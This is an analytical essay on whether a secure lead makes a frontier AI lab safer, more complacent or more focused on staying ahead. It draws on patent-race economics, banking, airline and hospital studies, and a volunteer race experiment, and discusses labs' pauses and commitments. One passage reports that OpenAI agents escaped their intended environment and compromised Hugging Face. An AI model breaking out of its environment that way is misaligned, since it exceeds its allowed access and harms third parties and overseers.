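A lab in a close race can have a clean record too, but its safety staff must answer the objection that a delay would let a rival overtake. A secure lead removes that objection, which should help safety staff if managers had been rejecting their advice because of rivals. If managers rejected it because they didn't believe it, the lead changes little, and another year of success may make them harder to persuade.

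The leader also meets new dangers first. A lab in second place can study the leader's accidents and fix its own models before they are capable enough to cause the same harm. The leader has only its own tests and near misses to go on, and Levinthal and March warn that even very capable organisations struggle to learn from a few ambiguous experiences. A rival a few weeks behind will soon run into the same problem and may publish something useful about it, but a leader that is a year ahead is on its own for much longer. Even a perfectly alert leader would have this disadvantage, but it makes a lapse in attention more harmful for the leader than for a follower.

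### Combining the two views

It is possible to put both views into one formula, offered here as an illustration and not as a published result. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a leader that is Δ ahead chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, as long as the gap is no larger than e. Suppose the leader still pays for that much safety, but its staff become less attentive as the gap grows, so that only a fraction 1 − cΔ of the safety work has any effect. Then

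real safety = (Δ/e)(1 − cΔ)

Here c is the rate at which attention falls. If c is 0, the leader never becomes complacent and the formula reduces to the original one. Once the gap exceeds e, the leader already chooses complete safety, so real safety is 1 − cΔ. The table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Gap | No complacency (c = 0) | Mild complacency (c = 0.5) | Strong complacency (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
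| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.33 (one third) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With strong complacency, safety rises until the lead reaches one third and then falls. A leader that is 0.5 ahead does enough work for complete safety but achieves only a quarter of it, which is less than a leader 0.2 ahead achieves. With mild complacency, safety keeps rising until the lead reaches 0.5. Beyond that, a larger lead adds no more safety work but still makes people less attentive.

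In this model, people who expect a lead to make a company safer and people who expect it to breed complacency mostly disagree about the size of c. They can agree about a very close race, because a slightly longer lead improves safety in every column when the gap is small. Nobody knows which row describes a real lead of six weeks or six months.

The size of c is just as uncertain. The drop of about one percentile in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study is weak evidence for a small effect, but the waste Leibenstein found in ordinary factories means it could be large. Both studies measured productivity, and attention to danger could fall much faster than productivity or hardly at all.

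The formula also makes attention depend only on the size of the lead, but how long the lead lasts probably matters too. Productivity in the protected companies fell further after two years than after one, and Audia and colleagues define success as a run of good results. If complacency takes years to develop, the leads of a few weeks that have been common since early 2024 are probably too short to cause much of it, and GPT-4's year-long lead is more likely to have caused it.

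If the second team noticed the leader's carelessness, it would also be less willing to concede, and the leader would have to give up some of the safety it had planned.

### When a quiet life is a careful one

Managers who avoid effort may also avoid risk. The protected managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study opened fewer plants. At a frontier lab, the nearest equivalent to opening a plant is perhaps training a much more capable model, which takes a lot of money, computing power and reorganisation. A manager who wanted a quiet life would be tempted to put it off.

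The same managers also closed fewer old plants. At a lab, the equivalent of closing a plant might be withdrawing a popular model with a known flaw, or shutting down internal AI agents that save everybody time. Either would start an argument, so a manager who dislikes arguments would probably do neither. A manager's preference for a quiet life is therefore good for the public if most of the risk comes from the next model, but bad if it comes from models already in use.

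The higher wages in the study could also support either side. If managers pay more to avoid conflict with their staff, those at a lab full of people who worry about AI might give safety researchers whatever computing power they ask for. But the same managers might well refuse a request to delay a release, because it would upset the product and sales teams.

All this assumes that the people who run frontier labs want a quiet life. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the average manager of a large manufacturing company, and suggest that an earlier study of takeovers found more empire-building because it looked at managers who were making acquisitions. People who start a company to build the world's most capable AI may be more like those managers. Given a secure lead, they might try to get further ahead rather than relax or become more careful.

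## The case that a lead is spent on staying ahead

On a third view, a leading lab uses its lead to stay ahead. Its managers never feel far enough ahead to stop, so they put the spare money, computing power and time into the next model. The lead grows, but safety work gets roughly the resources it would have had anyway, even if nobody is lazy or careless.

Economists have a reason to expect dominant firms to spend a lead on staying ahead, since a leader often has more to lose from a successful challenger than the challenger has to gain. Some critics of the labs add that a lab can come to see staying ahead as a duty if it trusts itself more than its rivals.

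### What a leader stands to lose

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the economic argument as it applies to companies racing to patent a new technology. Suppose a company sells the only product of its kind, and a challenger is trying to patent a substitute. If the challenger succeeds, the two companies will compete on price and both will earn less than the incumbent does now. The incumbent can prevent this by patenting the substitute first.

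| Who gets the patent | Incumbent's profit | Challenger's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Challenger | $40 million | $30 million | $70 million |

The patent is worth $30 million to the challenger, so the challenger will spend no more than that on research. It is worth $60 million to the incumbent, which can spend slightly over $30 million, win the race and keep almost $70 million. The incumbent wins even if its researchers are worse. If it had to spend $1.80 for every dollar the challenger spent, winning would cost about $54 million and leave it with $46 million, more than the $40 million it would earn after losing.

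The result depends on competition reducing total profit. If the two products appealed to different customers, the incumbent might earn $70 million after the challenger's entry and the challenger $50 million. The incumbent would have only $30 million at stake, so the challenger would outspend it. Either case could apply to frontier labs. A business can often switch from one lab's model to another's, which pushes prices down, but the market has also grown fast enough for several labs to gain revenue at once.

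Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their argument assumes nobody can sell a patent. A challenger that won the race could sell its patent to the incumbent for more than it would earn by competing. Salant showed that if such sales are possible, a challenger that is better at research always wins. The objection is weaker for AI labs. A trailing lab could in principle license a breakthrough to the leader or sell itself, but labs guard their methods closely, and competition authorities might block a merger.

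A more important difference is that no patent keeps rivals away from the frontier. Another lab can match the best model a few weeks later, so the leader's spending only gains it time, and it has to spend again with every new model to stay ahead. If the profits in the table were annual, each extra month of lead would be worth $5 million to the leader, while arriving a month sooner would be worth $2.5 million to the challenger. The leader therefore has twice as much reason to spend.

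Taken literally, Gilbert and Newbery's model could also support the view that leaders relax. As *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, luck plays no part in their race, so even a tiny advantage lets the leader behave like a monopolist and still win. The challenger doesn't try, because it knows it would lose. In several other models of the time, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of a discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and they all compete hard until one succeeds.

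Frontier AI seems to fall between these extremes. A lab benefits from its past work, but the leading model has changed so often since early 2024 that rivals clearly don't give up when they are only slightly behind. A lab with a small lead therefore has to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

A leading lab would have less reason to hurry if no rival were close, because its new model would take sales from its old one, whereas a challenger's sales would all be new. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point about monopolists in 1962. The pre-emption argument therefore hardly applies to a lab that considers its lead secure, and it supports the third view only if labs never feel that way.

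### Money for safety, but not time

The incumbent in the example has almost $70 million left after winning, and it could spend some of this on safety. But each month it waits shortens its lead by a month. A lab that followed this logic might hire more safety researchers each year and still hardly ever delay a model for their work. Computing power falls between money and time, since chips that run safety experiments are not training the next model.

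To stay ahead, a company may also take on bills that make it harder to slow down later. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's amended filing lists longer-term computing commitments of $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. Another $213.8 billion is conditional or open to termination, so Anthropic has some room to cut back. Anthropic also has two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A company with such bills, which could also lose a large supplier within months, may feel insecure even when its models are the best.

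### Staying ahead as a duty

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and wrote to former colleagues about three months after leaving. In that message, Zarkesh describes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on greed. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good with advanced AI, keeping it ahead looks altruistic. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because the alternative seems to be a less careful company in the lead.

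Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it. Eventually it came to welcome progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic also backed down on safety policies. It dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions and reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models.

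This is one former employee's interpretation, and a company can change its mind for good reasons as the technology changes. But the changes Zarkesh lists all made it easier for Anthropic to compete. Thompson (2026), writing as a business analyst, argues similarly in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

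The moral case for staying ahead weakens if rivals turn out to be responsible too. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Individual researchers have a similar incentive, because thinking better of competitors means asking whether their own work has made the world worse. This kind of distrust reduces safety in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, where a team with a given lead takes fewer precautions when the teams are more hostile to each other.

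A distrustful lab will tend to see its rivals' safety measures as competitive moves. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining loss an olive branch, because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no promise that others would follow. But Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may also expect limits based on this measure to favour it, which gives a distrustful rival a selfish motive to point to.

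Anthropic's response doesn't clearly support either account. It published its own figures in reply, as a lab that wanted to cooperate would. Kaplan, its chief science officer, objects that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which might look self-serving if Zarkesh hadn't raised the same objection. Zarkesh also expects reasonable objections to every possible way of pacing AI, and doubts that even Anthropic can always separate them from its competitive interests.

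Distrust would also weaken the race to the top. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's example may have little effect on other labs unless they trust each other and cooperate.

### The pause at the end

CA23 tries to infer Anthropic's strategy from its conduct. It predicts that Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. After that, Anthropic will finish the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI, and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. If CA23 is right, Anthropic will keep extending its lead until the pause, and the safety of the plan will depend heavily on what it achieves during the pause.

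CA23 expects a lead of less than a month. Even the 14-day wait that Anthropic has offered after each frontier-advancing model would use up about half of a one-month lead if all other research stopped during the wait. In practice, other work would continue, so the wait would use up less of the lead but also achieve less.

The pause is also easy to postpone. A lab with a two-month lead can reason that another half-year of fast work might extend it to three, allowing a longer pause. At three months, it can reason the same way about four. If the lead shrinks instead, the lab has to rebuild it before it can pause. Both a growing lead and a shrinking one can therefore be reasons to wait, unless the lab has decided in advance what would make it pause. Alexander's case for waiting until the last moment may still be right, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a lab was waiting for that moment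 or putting off the pause indefinitely.

CA23 also gives several arguments in Anthropic's favour, including that very few people have laid out a complete plan for getting through the arrival of superintelligence, and that commercial success helps a company influence policy. It allows that the strategy might be the best available if there were almost no risk of misalignment. Much of the dispute depends on how large that risk is. A pause of a few weeks might be plenty if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, Anthropic will have spent years speeding up to gain a few weeks that are not enough.

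AI company leaders often say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he is unsure whether that makes it moral to take part. But he is confident that people who take it on themselves to build superintelligence have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances they are racing in.

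This is a useful test because a lab can advocate publicly and lose very little of its lead. A lab that stops work for two months may lose its place, but its chief executive can explain the danger and ask for binding rules without delaying any model. Soares complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject.

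One interview is weak evidence, and other evidence favours Anthropic. Zarkesh credits the company with working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei's latest essay on pacing lists five things that AI legislation should include. Soares's standard is much higher, since he asks a company to do everything it can.

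### No lead, nothing to spend

Defenders of the leading labs reply that a lab must have a lead before it can spend it on safety. If a lab that is two weeks ahead pauses for a month, it ends up two weeks behind, and the new leader may be less careful. On this argument, extending the lead can be a first step toward reinvesting it in safety.

Anthropic makes a related argument about pauses, warning in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A leader that wanted to pause could not easily check whether its rivals had paused too.

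The problem is real, but a lab can cite it whether it is two weeks ahead or two years. The defence would be much more convincing if the lab announced how many months' lead would be enough and what it would do with them. It is also a better excuse for not waiting than for not spending more on safety, since a company that can't risk a month's delay may still be able to hire more people to look for dangerous behaviour in its models.

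### What would count against the view

If labs mainly use their leads to stay ahead, safety spending should follow revenue. A lab that keeps giving 6% of its research computing to safety, the figure Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, will triple its safety computing when its computing budget triples, without giving up anything. The safety share is therefore more informative than the total. If labs use their leads to invest more in safety, the share should rise as a lead grows and fall when a rival gets close. If they use their leads only to stay ahead, it should stay about the same. Figures covering several changes of leader could settle this, but one week's figure cannot.

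If this view is right, labs will also put off planned slowdowns until an accident or a rule forces them to act. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 partly fits, since it paused some work after a shock rather than after gaining a comfortable lead. According to Axios, the pause covered parts of its frontier development and came after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

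Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to Fortune (2026), he favours binding rules for every company, which would let OpenAI slow down without losing its place. But he also wants labs to slow down voluntarily, and a company that cared only about its lead would have no reason to do that.

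Better evidence against the view comes from Anthropic, which had at most a narrow lead over OpenAI when it delayed a training run and moved capability researchers to safety work. A sceptic could answer that a lab gives up little by delaying one run if it can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. Moving the researchers is harder to dismiss, because they could have worked on those improvements.

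Even so, a lab that wanted only to stay ahead might make some of these choices to keep its staff. Fortune reports that employees at the labs have begun asking former colleagues whether they want to keep helping build a technology that could cause a catastrophe. If enough researchers would leave a reckless company, safety work helps protect the lead. A clearer counterexample would be a lab that slowed down on a schedule it had set in advance and, even after a rival overtook it, finished the safety work before speeding up again.

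## Does a cushion make organisations more careful? Experiment and industry data

No frontier lab has clearly held a secure lead for long, so most of the evidence on the three views comes from elsewhere. Researchers can set up a race between volunteers and watch how the leaders behave. They can also study airlines, banks and hospitals, where accident counts exist and many organisations have had different amounts of money and numbers of rivals.

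Money and freedom from rivals are worth considering separately in the industry data, because they had different effects in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A lab with a secure lead would probably have some of both.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

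Unsafe moves built up the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of moves that were Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback.

Under these rules, even a selfish player has a reason to become careful once in front. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play Safe tie and get 59 units each. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who makes one Unsafe move wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, after allowing for a 10% risk of a setback. A second Unsafe move doesn't raise the chance of winning and cuts the expected payoff to about 89. If the maximum risk is 10% instead, further Unsafe moves make almost no difference to the payoff.

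Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles in a separate task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

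The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. When two players were level, the odds that one who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of being ahead depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table converts the researchers' estimates into odds.

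| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | Down 26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Down 8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Up 19% |
| Both played Unsafe | Up 23% |

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead tends to reduce Unsafe play, but that holds only for leaders who had just played Safe. The 26% drop is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). There is stronger evidence of a difference between leaders who had just played Safe and those who had just played Unsafe (p = 0.011). In a simpler analysis that averages over all four situations, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

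In this game, a player can get ahead only by making more Unsafe moves than the rival. Every leader had therefore made Unsafe moves, and the table separates those who had stopped from those who had not. Some players may have formed a habit of choosing Unsafe, or may have preferred it from the start. In either case, a lab that gained its lead by skipping tests may well keep skipping them. The experiment has no counterpart to a lab that leads because it has better researchers or more computing power.

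Few of the leads were secure, either. Suppose a player is one step ahead after five rounds and then plays Safe, while the rival plays Unsafe every time. The rival overtakes three rounds later, and the race has a 51% chance of lasting that long. Even the largest possible lead at that point, 2.5 steps, has a 26% chance of disappearing in this way. The results are therefore mostly evidence about the effect of being ahead, and much less about the effect of feeling secure in that lead.

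A player who made Unsafe moves also put nobody else at risk, whereas a lab that cuts corners may harm people who have no stake in the race, and it can leave that harm out of its calculations. Players could only stop taking risks; they could not invest in safety, as a lab can when it pays for research or better security.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move somewhat supports Amodei's race to the top, since a careful leader might make its rival more careful, but copying also spreads carelessness. In a simulation that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain their results, players who opened with Safe and then copied the rival did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while players who always chose Unsafe did best when it was 10%. A leader's good example may therefore work only if carelessness seriously harms the careless company itself.

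### Richer airlines and safer factories

Airlines make good test cases because they publish their finances and cannot easily hide a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profit margins the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

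Good management could explain both an airline's profits and its safety, so Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profits and safety became stronger. An airline tended to have more accidents after years that were financially bad by its own standards, which is decent evidence that money itself affects safety.

But Rose found no clear effect among the six largest airlines. Regulators may have watched these airlines more closely, or the airlines may have found it easier to raise money when profits fell. If the second explanation is right, a richer frontier lab might not become much safer, because investors already supply the leading labs with enormous sums. Computing power is often harder for these labs to get than money, so an extra billion dollars does little for safety researchers who are waiting for chips.

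Profit may also matter less than how close a company is to its target. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were very close to its goal. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that results were above or below the goal. Madsen thinks people unknowingly take risks to reach a goal.

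Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found much the same pattern in workplace injuries. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, their study found that companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably.

If labs behave like this, the danger comes when a lab can almost reach first place or can only just hold it. A lab six months ahead would have less reason to skip a test than one two weeks ahead. However, the benefit of a lead depends on the lab keeping the same target, and the successful participants in the experiment by Audia and colleagues set themselves higher goals. A lab that wanted a three-month lead might, once it had one, decide it needed six months, and its staff would again be straining to reach a target.

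Money can also make a company slower to respond to danger. Greve and Gaba studied when airlines replace aircraft to improve safety. INSEAD reports that airlines with disappointing profits were more likely to do so, while prosperous ones reacted less, perhaps because they could survive a scandal. Greve and Gaba do accept, though, that airlines tend to have worse safety records when profits are low.

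These findings can both be true. Senior managers buy the aircraft, and they know that a crash could put a weak company out of business. Mechanics and crews make many smaller decisions, often under pressure to save time. A struggling airline could therefore have a newer fleet and worse maintenance. Similarly, a lab under pressure could adopt an impressive safety policy while its engineers rush the checks.

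The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of money on safety is Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), which combined injury records from US factories and other workplaces for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Cohn and Wardlaw identified three events that gave some companies more cash than others for reasons unrelated to safety.

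In 2004, Congress let companies with foreign profits bring them home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due had to find cash to repay it. As the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, oil producers had more to spend on their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell where cash increased and rose where it became scarce. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a large increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) would cut injuries by 8.7% based on the tax evidence, 11.9% based on the credit evidence and 8.4% based on the oil evidence.

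The tax comparison is the most convincing, because the sites that benefited closely resembled those that did not, and their injury rates had followed similar trends beforehand. In the credit crisis, the two groups differed in many ways from the start. The oil result is based on 150 sites belonging to only 19 companies. Still, the same bias would have to be present in three unrelated events to explain all the results.

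Cohn and Wardlaw also explain why safety suffers when cash is short. Much safety spending goes on maintenance, training and supervision, whose benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure because nobody can observe the accidents they prevent. A manager who needs to save money this quarter can cut this spending without an obvious loss. The benefits of safety research at an AI lab are also slow and hard to measure, so an executive could postpone an evaluation more easily than a product launch.

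An earlier study by Filer and Golbe seemed to contradict this, because companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company short of money may cut the precautions that inspectors don't check. If so, an AI lab under pressure might become more dangerous even while keeping all its published promises.

Companies have financial reasons to prevent injuries, because workers expect higher pay for dangerous jobs and accidents stop production. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Factory owners therefore get back some of what they spend on safety. A lab that protects strangers from a future cyberattack may get back much less, so the same amount of spare cash could raise its safety spending by less.

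### Too much slack

An organisation can also have more slack than it can use well. In 1996, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati published a study of departments in two multinational companies. They asked managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget, and treated a smaller expected drop as a sign of more slack. They then compared each department's slack with the innovations it had introduced.

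In one study, departments with moderate slack innovated most. Those with very little lacked the resources to experiment, while those with a great deal let weak projects continue. The study measured innovation rather than safety, and it relied on managers' own reports. But safety research at a lab is a kind of innovation, so the same pattern may apply. A team that can fund any experiment may stop asking which ones would change a decision, and a team that struggles to get chips may never try an unusual idea.

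The finding suggests that doubling a safety budget might produce much less than twice the safety. It does not mean that today's leading labs have too much slack, since they seem to be short of computing power.

### When a licence is worth protecting

The best-known argument that weak competition makes companies careful comes from banking. A bank's charter, or licence to operate, is worth more if the bank has few competitors and can expect high profits for years. If the bank fails, its owners lose those profits.

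For example, suppose a bank can raise its expected profit by $10 million by making riskier loans, but the loans bring a 10% chance of failure. If its future profits are worth $50 million, the extra risk costs the owners an expected $5 million, and they gain by taking it. If its future profits are worth $200 million, the same risk costs them an expected $20 million, and they should refuse. Neither calculation includes what depositors or the government would lose.

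Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why US deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years before serious problems began in the early 1980s. Deposit insurance gives banks a reason to gamble, because the insurer pays depositors if a bank fails. Keeley proposed that banks had avoided excessive risk because their charters were valuable, and that growing competition had made the charters worth less. Keeley tested this using data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies. Those with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on uninsured borrowing.

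Banks with market power may differ from other banks in many ways, so this could be a coincidence. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) makes a better comparison using a nineteenth-century US rule. Founders of a national bank had to put up twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, new banks faced the higher requirement, but existing ones did not. The paper compares existing banks in towns that had just passed 6,000 with those in towns that had fallen just short.

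Over the next ten years, the protected banks' lending grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less, compared with average growth of about 27%. They held more capital relative to their loans, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower. The average failure rate was only 4%, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but the direction fits Keeley's theory.

This study comes closest of the industry studies to testing a secure lead. The protected banks changed their behaviour even in towns where the number of competitors stayed the same, and they slowed their lending soon after the census, before a new bank would have had time to open. Their view of how likely a rival was to arrive had changed, but they had received no extra money and no government was prepared to rescue them.

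Yet the banks became safer largely by growing more slowly, which hurt their towns, where farm output per person was lower ten years later. Carlson and colleagues (2022) therefore conclude in the published version that competition can bring both growth and instability. The equivalent for a lab would be to train new, more powerful models less often. A lab that used its secure lead to speed up would be doing the opposite.

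Other economists doubt that competition generally makes banks riskier. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, call the evidence "mixed" and argue that concentration can increase risk. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans. Borrowers then choose riskier projects, because a safe project would not cover the interest, and the bank loses money when those projects fail.

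Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) replied in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from borrowers who repay, which leaves it less able to cover losses. With both effects, the risk of failure can be highest when banks face either very little competition or a lot of it. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability.

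The dispute matters less for AI than for banking. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism works through borrowers, and a higher price for a model gives a lab's customers no obvious reason to become reckless. The idea that a company protects a valuable future applies more easily to AI, but only to disasters that would destroy that future. If the bank with $200 million at stake expected only a quarter of failures to hurt its owners, the extra risk would cost them $5 million, and the gamble would be profitable again. A lab may feel equally free to gamble if it thinks nobody could trace the harm to its model.

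### When rivals improve safety

English hospitals provide strong evidence on the other side. From 2006, the government encouraged patients to choose where to have planned treatment and paid hospitals a fixed price for each case. A hospital could not win patients by being cheaper, so it had to compete on quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many others nearby with those that had few, before and after the change.

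Death rates fell more where patients had more choice, and costs did not rise. Heart attack deaths also fell more in these areas, although ambulances take most of those patients to a nearby hospital regardless of their choice. Competition for planned operations seems to have made managers run the whole hospital better. Leibenstein's account of slack effort would predict this result, which counts against the idea that a comfortable organisation will look after quality by itself.

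Nuclear power is a test case with much larger potential harm. Around 2000, roughly half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, and found that safety did not get worse, despite many people's fears that the new owners would neglect it. On some measures safety improved, even though the reactors produced more power.

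A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a breakdown on to its customers, but an independent owner lost money every day, so better maintenance served both profit and safety. Profit and safety coincide less often at an AI lab. A model with a hidden flaw can keep earning money until somebody exploits the flaw, and taking the model offline for testing loses revenue.

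Airlines also faced new competition after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety afterwards, and weak signs that accident rates had improved compared with the earlier trend. But the government still regulated safety, with inspectors setting rules for maintenance and training, so airlines could not compete by abandoning those rules.

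Software companies have had no such inspectors for most of their history. In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied security flaws that appeared in several companies' products at once. Companies released fixes faster when more of their direct rivals shared the flaw. They also moved faster when companies in other markets shared it, which suggests that fear of losing customers was only part of the reason. Once one company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and companies that haven't fixed it look slow by comparison.

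A later study of web browsers, published by Arrah-Marie Jo in 2017, found that browser makers fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, but that the benefit shrank if one company became too dominant. Browsers are mostly free and their makers earn money in other ways, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier study. It would fit a lab that works better with some lead but becomes less careful once no rival can threaten it. But the data cover so few browser makers that one company's habits could greatly affect the result.

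### How strong the evidence is

The table sets the main industry studies side by side. Those above the bank studies concern money or slack, and the rest concern rivals.

| Study | What it compares | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, airlines | Accidents after good and bad years for profit | 7.4% fewer accidents for 7.6 points more margin | The overall estimate is only just distinguishable from chance |
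| Madsen, airlines (from BYU) | Accidents near to and far from a profit target | 7% lower risk for each 10% away from the target | A company can beat its target and still be poor |
| Cohn and Wardlaw, workplaces | Injuries after three shocks to cash | 8% to 12% fewer injuries for a large rise in cash flow | They had to estimate how much cash each shock supplied |
| Nohria and Gulati, two multinationals | Departments with more and less slack | Innovation rises with slack and then falls | It did not measure safety |
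| Keeley, banks | Banks with more and less market power | More capital and lower borrowing costs with market power | Other changes in banking happened at the same time |
| Carlson and colleagues, banks | Towns just above and below 6,000 people | Failure rate about 5 points lower with protection | Small-town lending in the 1800s is a long way from AI |
| Gaynor and colleagues, hospitals | Areas with more and less choice after 2006 | Deaths fell more where there was more choice | Prices were fixed, so only quality could attract patients |
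| Hausman, nuclear plants | Reactors before and after sale | Safety no worse, and sometimes better | New owners also brought new managers |
| Arora and colleagues, software | Flaws that many or few rivals share | Faster fixes with more rivals | A fast fix says little about how many flaws remain |
| Jo, web browsers | More and less concentrated markets | Faster fixes with concentration, less so for a dominant firm | Very few companies |

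The studies mostly agree that companies with more cash have somewhat fewer accidents, and none suggests that a rich company becomes many times safer than a poor one. Their results on the effect of rivals conflict, probably because of differences in what customers can see and who suffers when something goes wrong.

### Which industry is most like frontier AI

Hospitals are a poor comparison for frontier AI companies because the people at risk are the hospital's own patients, and they or their doctors can learn something about its quality before they choose. Much of the potential harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it. A company that uses the model to write software has little reason to switch suppliers just because the model might also help someone design a pathogen.

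Airlines and factories are also imperfect models for AI, because the people they put at risk can respond. Passengers avoid an airline after a crash, and workers can ask for more pay or leave. Nuclear plants are a closer match, since a bad accident would harm the public over a wide area. But a US reactor operates under a regulator that can shut it down, and no AI lab has faced such close oversight. Hausman's result therefore shows that competition can be compatible with safety when strict rules are already in place, but it is weak support for letting labs compete without them.

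Banks resemble frontier AI companies in the two ways that matter most here. A bank's customers can't easily judge the risks in its loans, and when it fails, much of the loss falls on depositors, taxpayers and other banks. The best-designed study of banks found that protection from rivals made them more careful. If frontier AI works the same way, a secure lead should lower the risks that could destroy the lab.

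A small-town bank that made riskier loans could hope for a few years of higher profit, but a lab that gambles on a more powerful model may hope for a dominant position in the whole economy. That prize could grow along with the value of what the lab already has. The banker's reason for caution would then be much weaker for the lab, which would have more to lose but also far more to gain.

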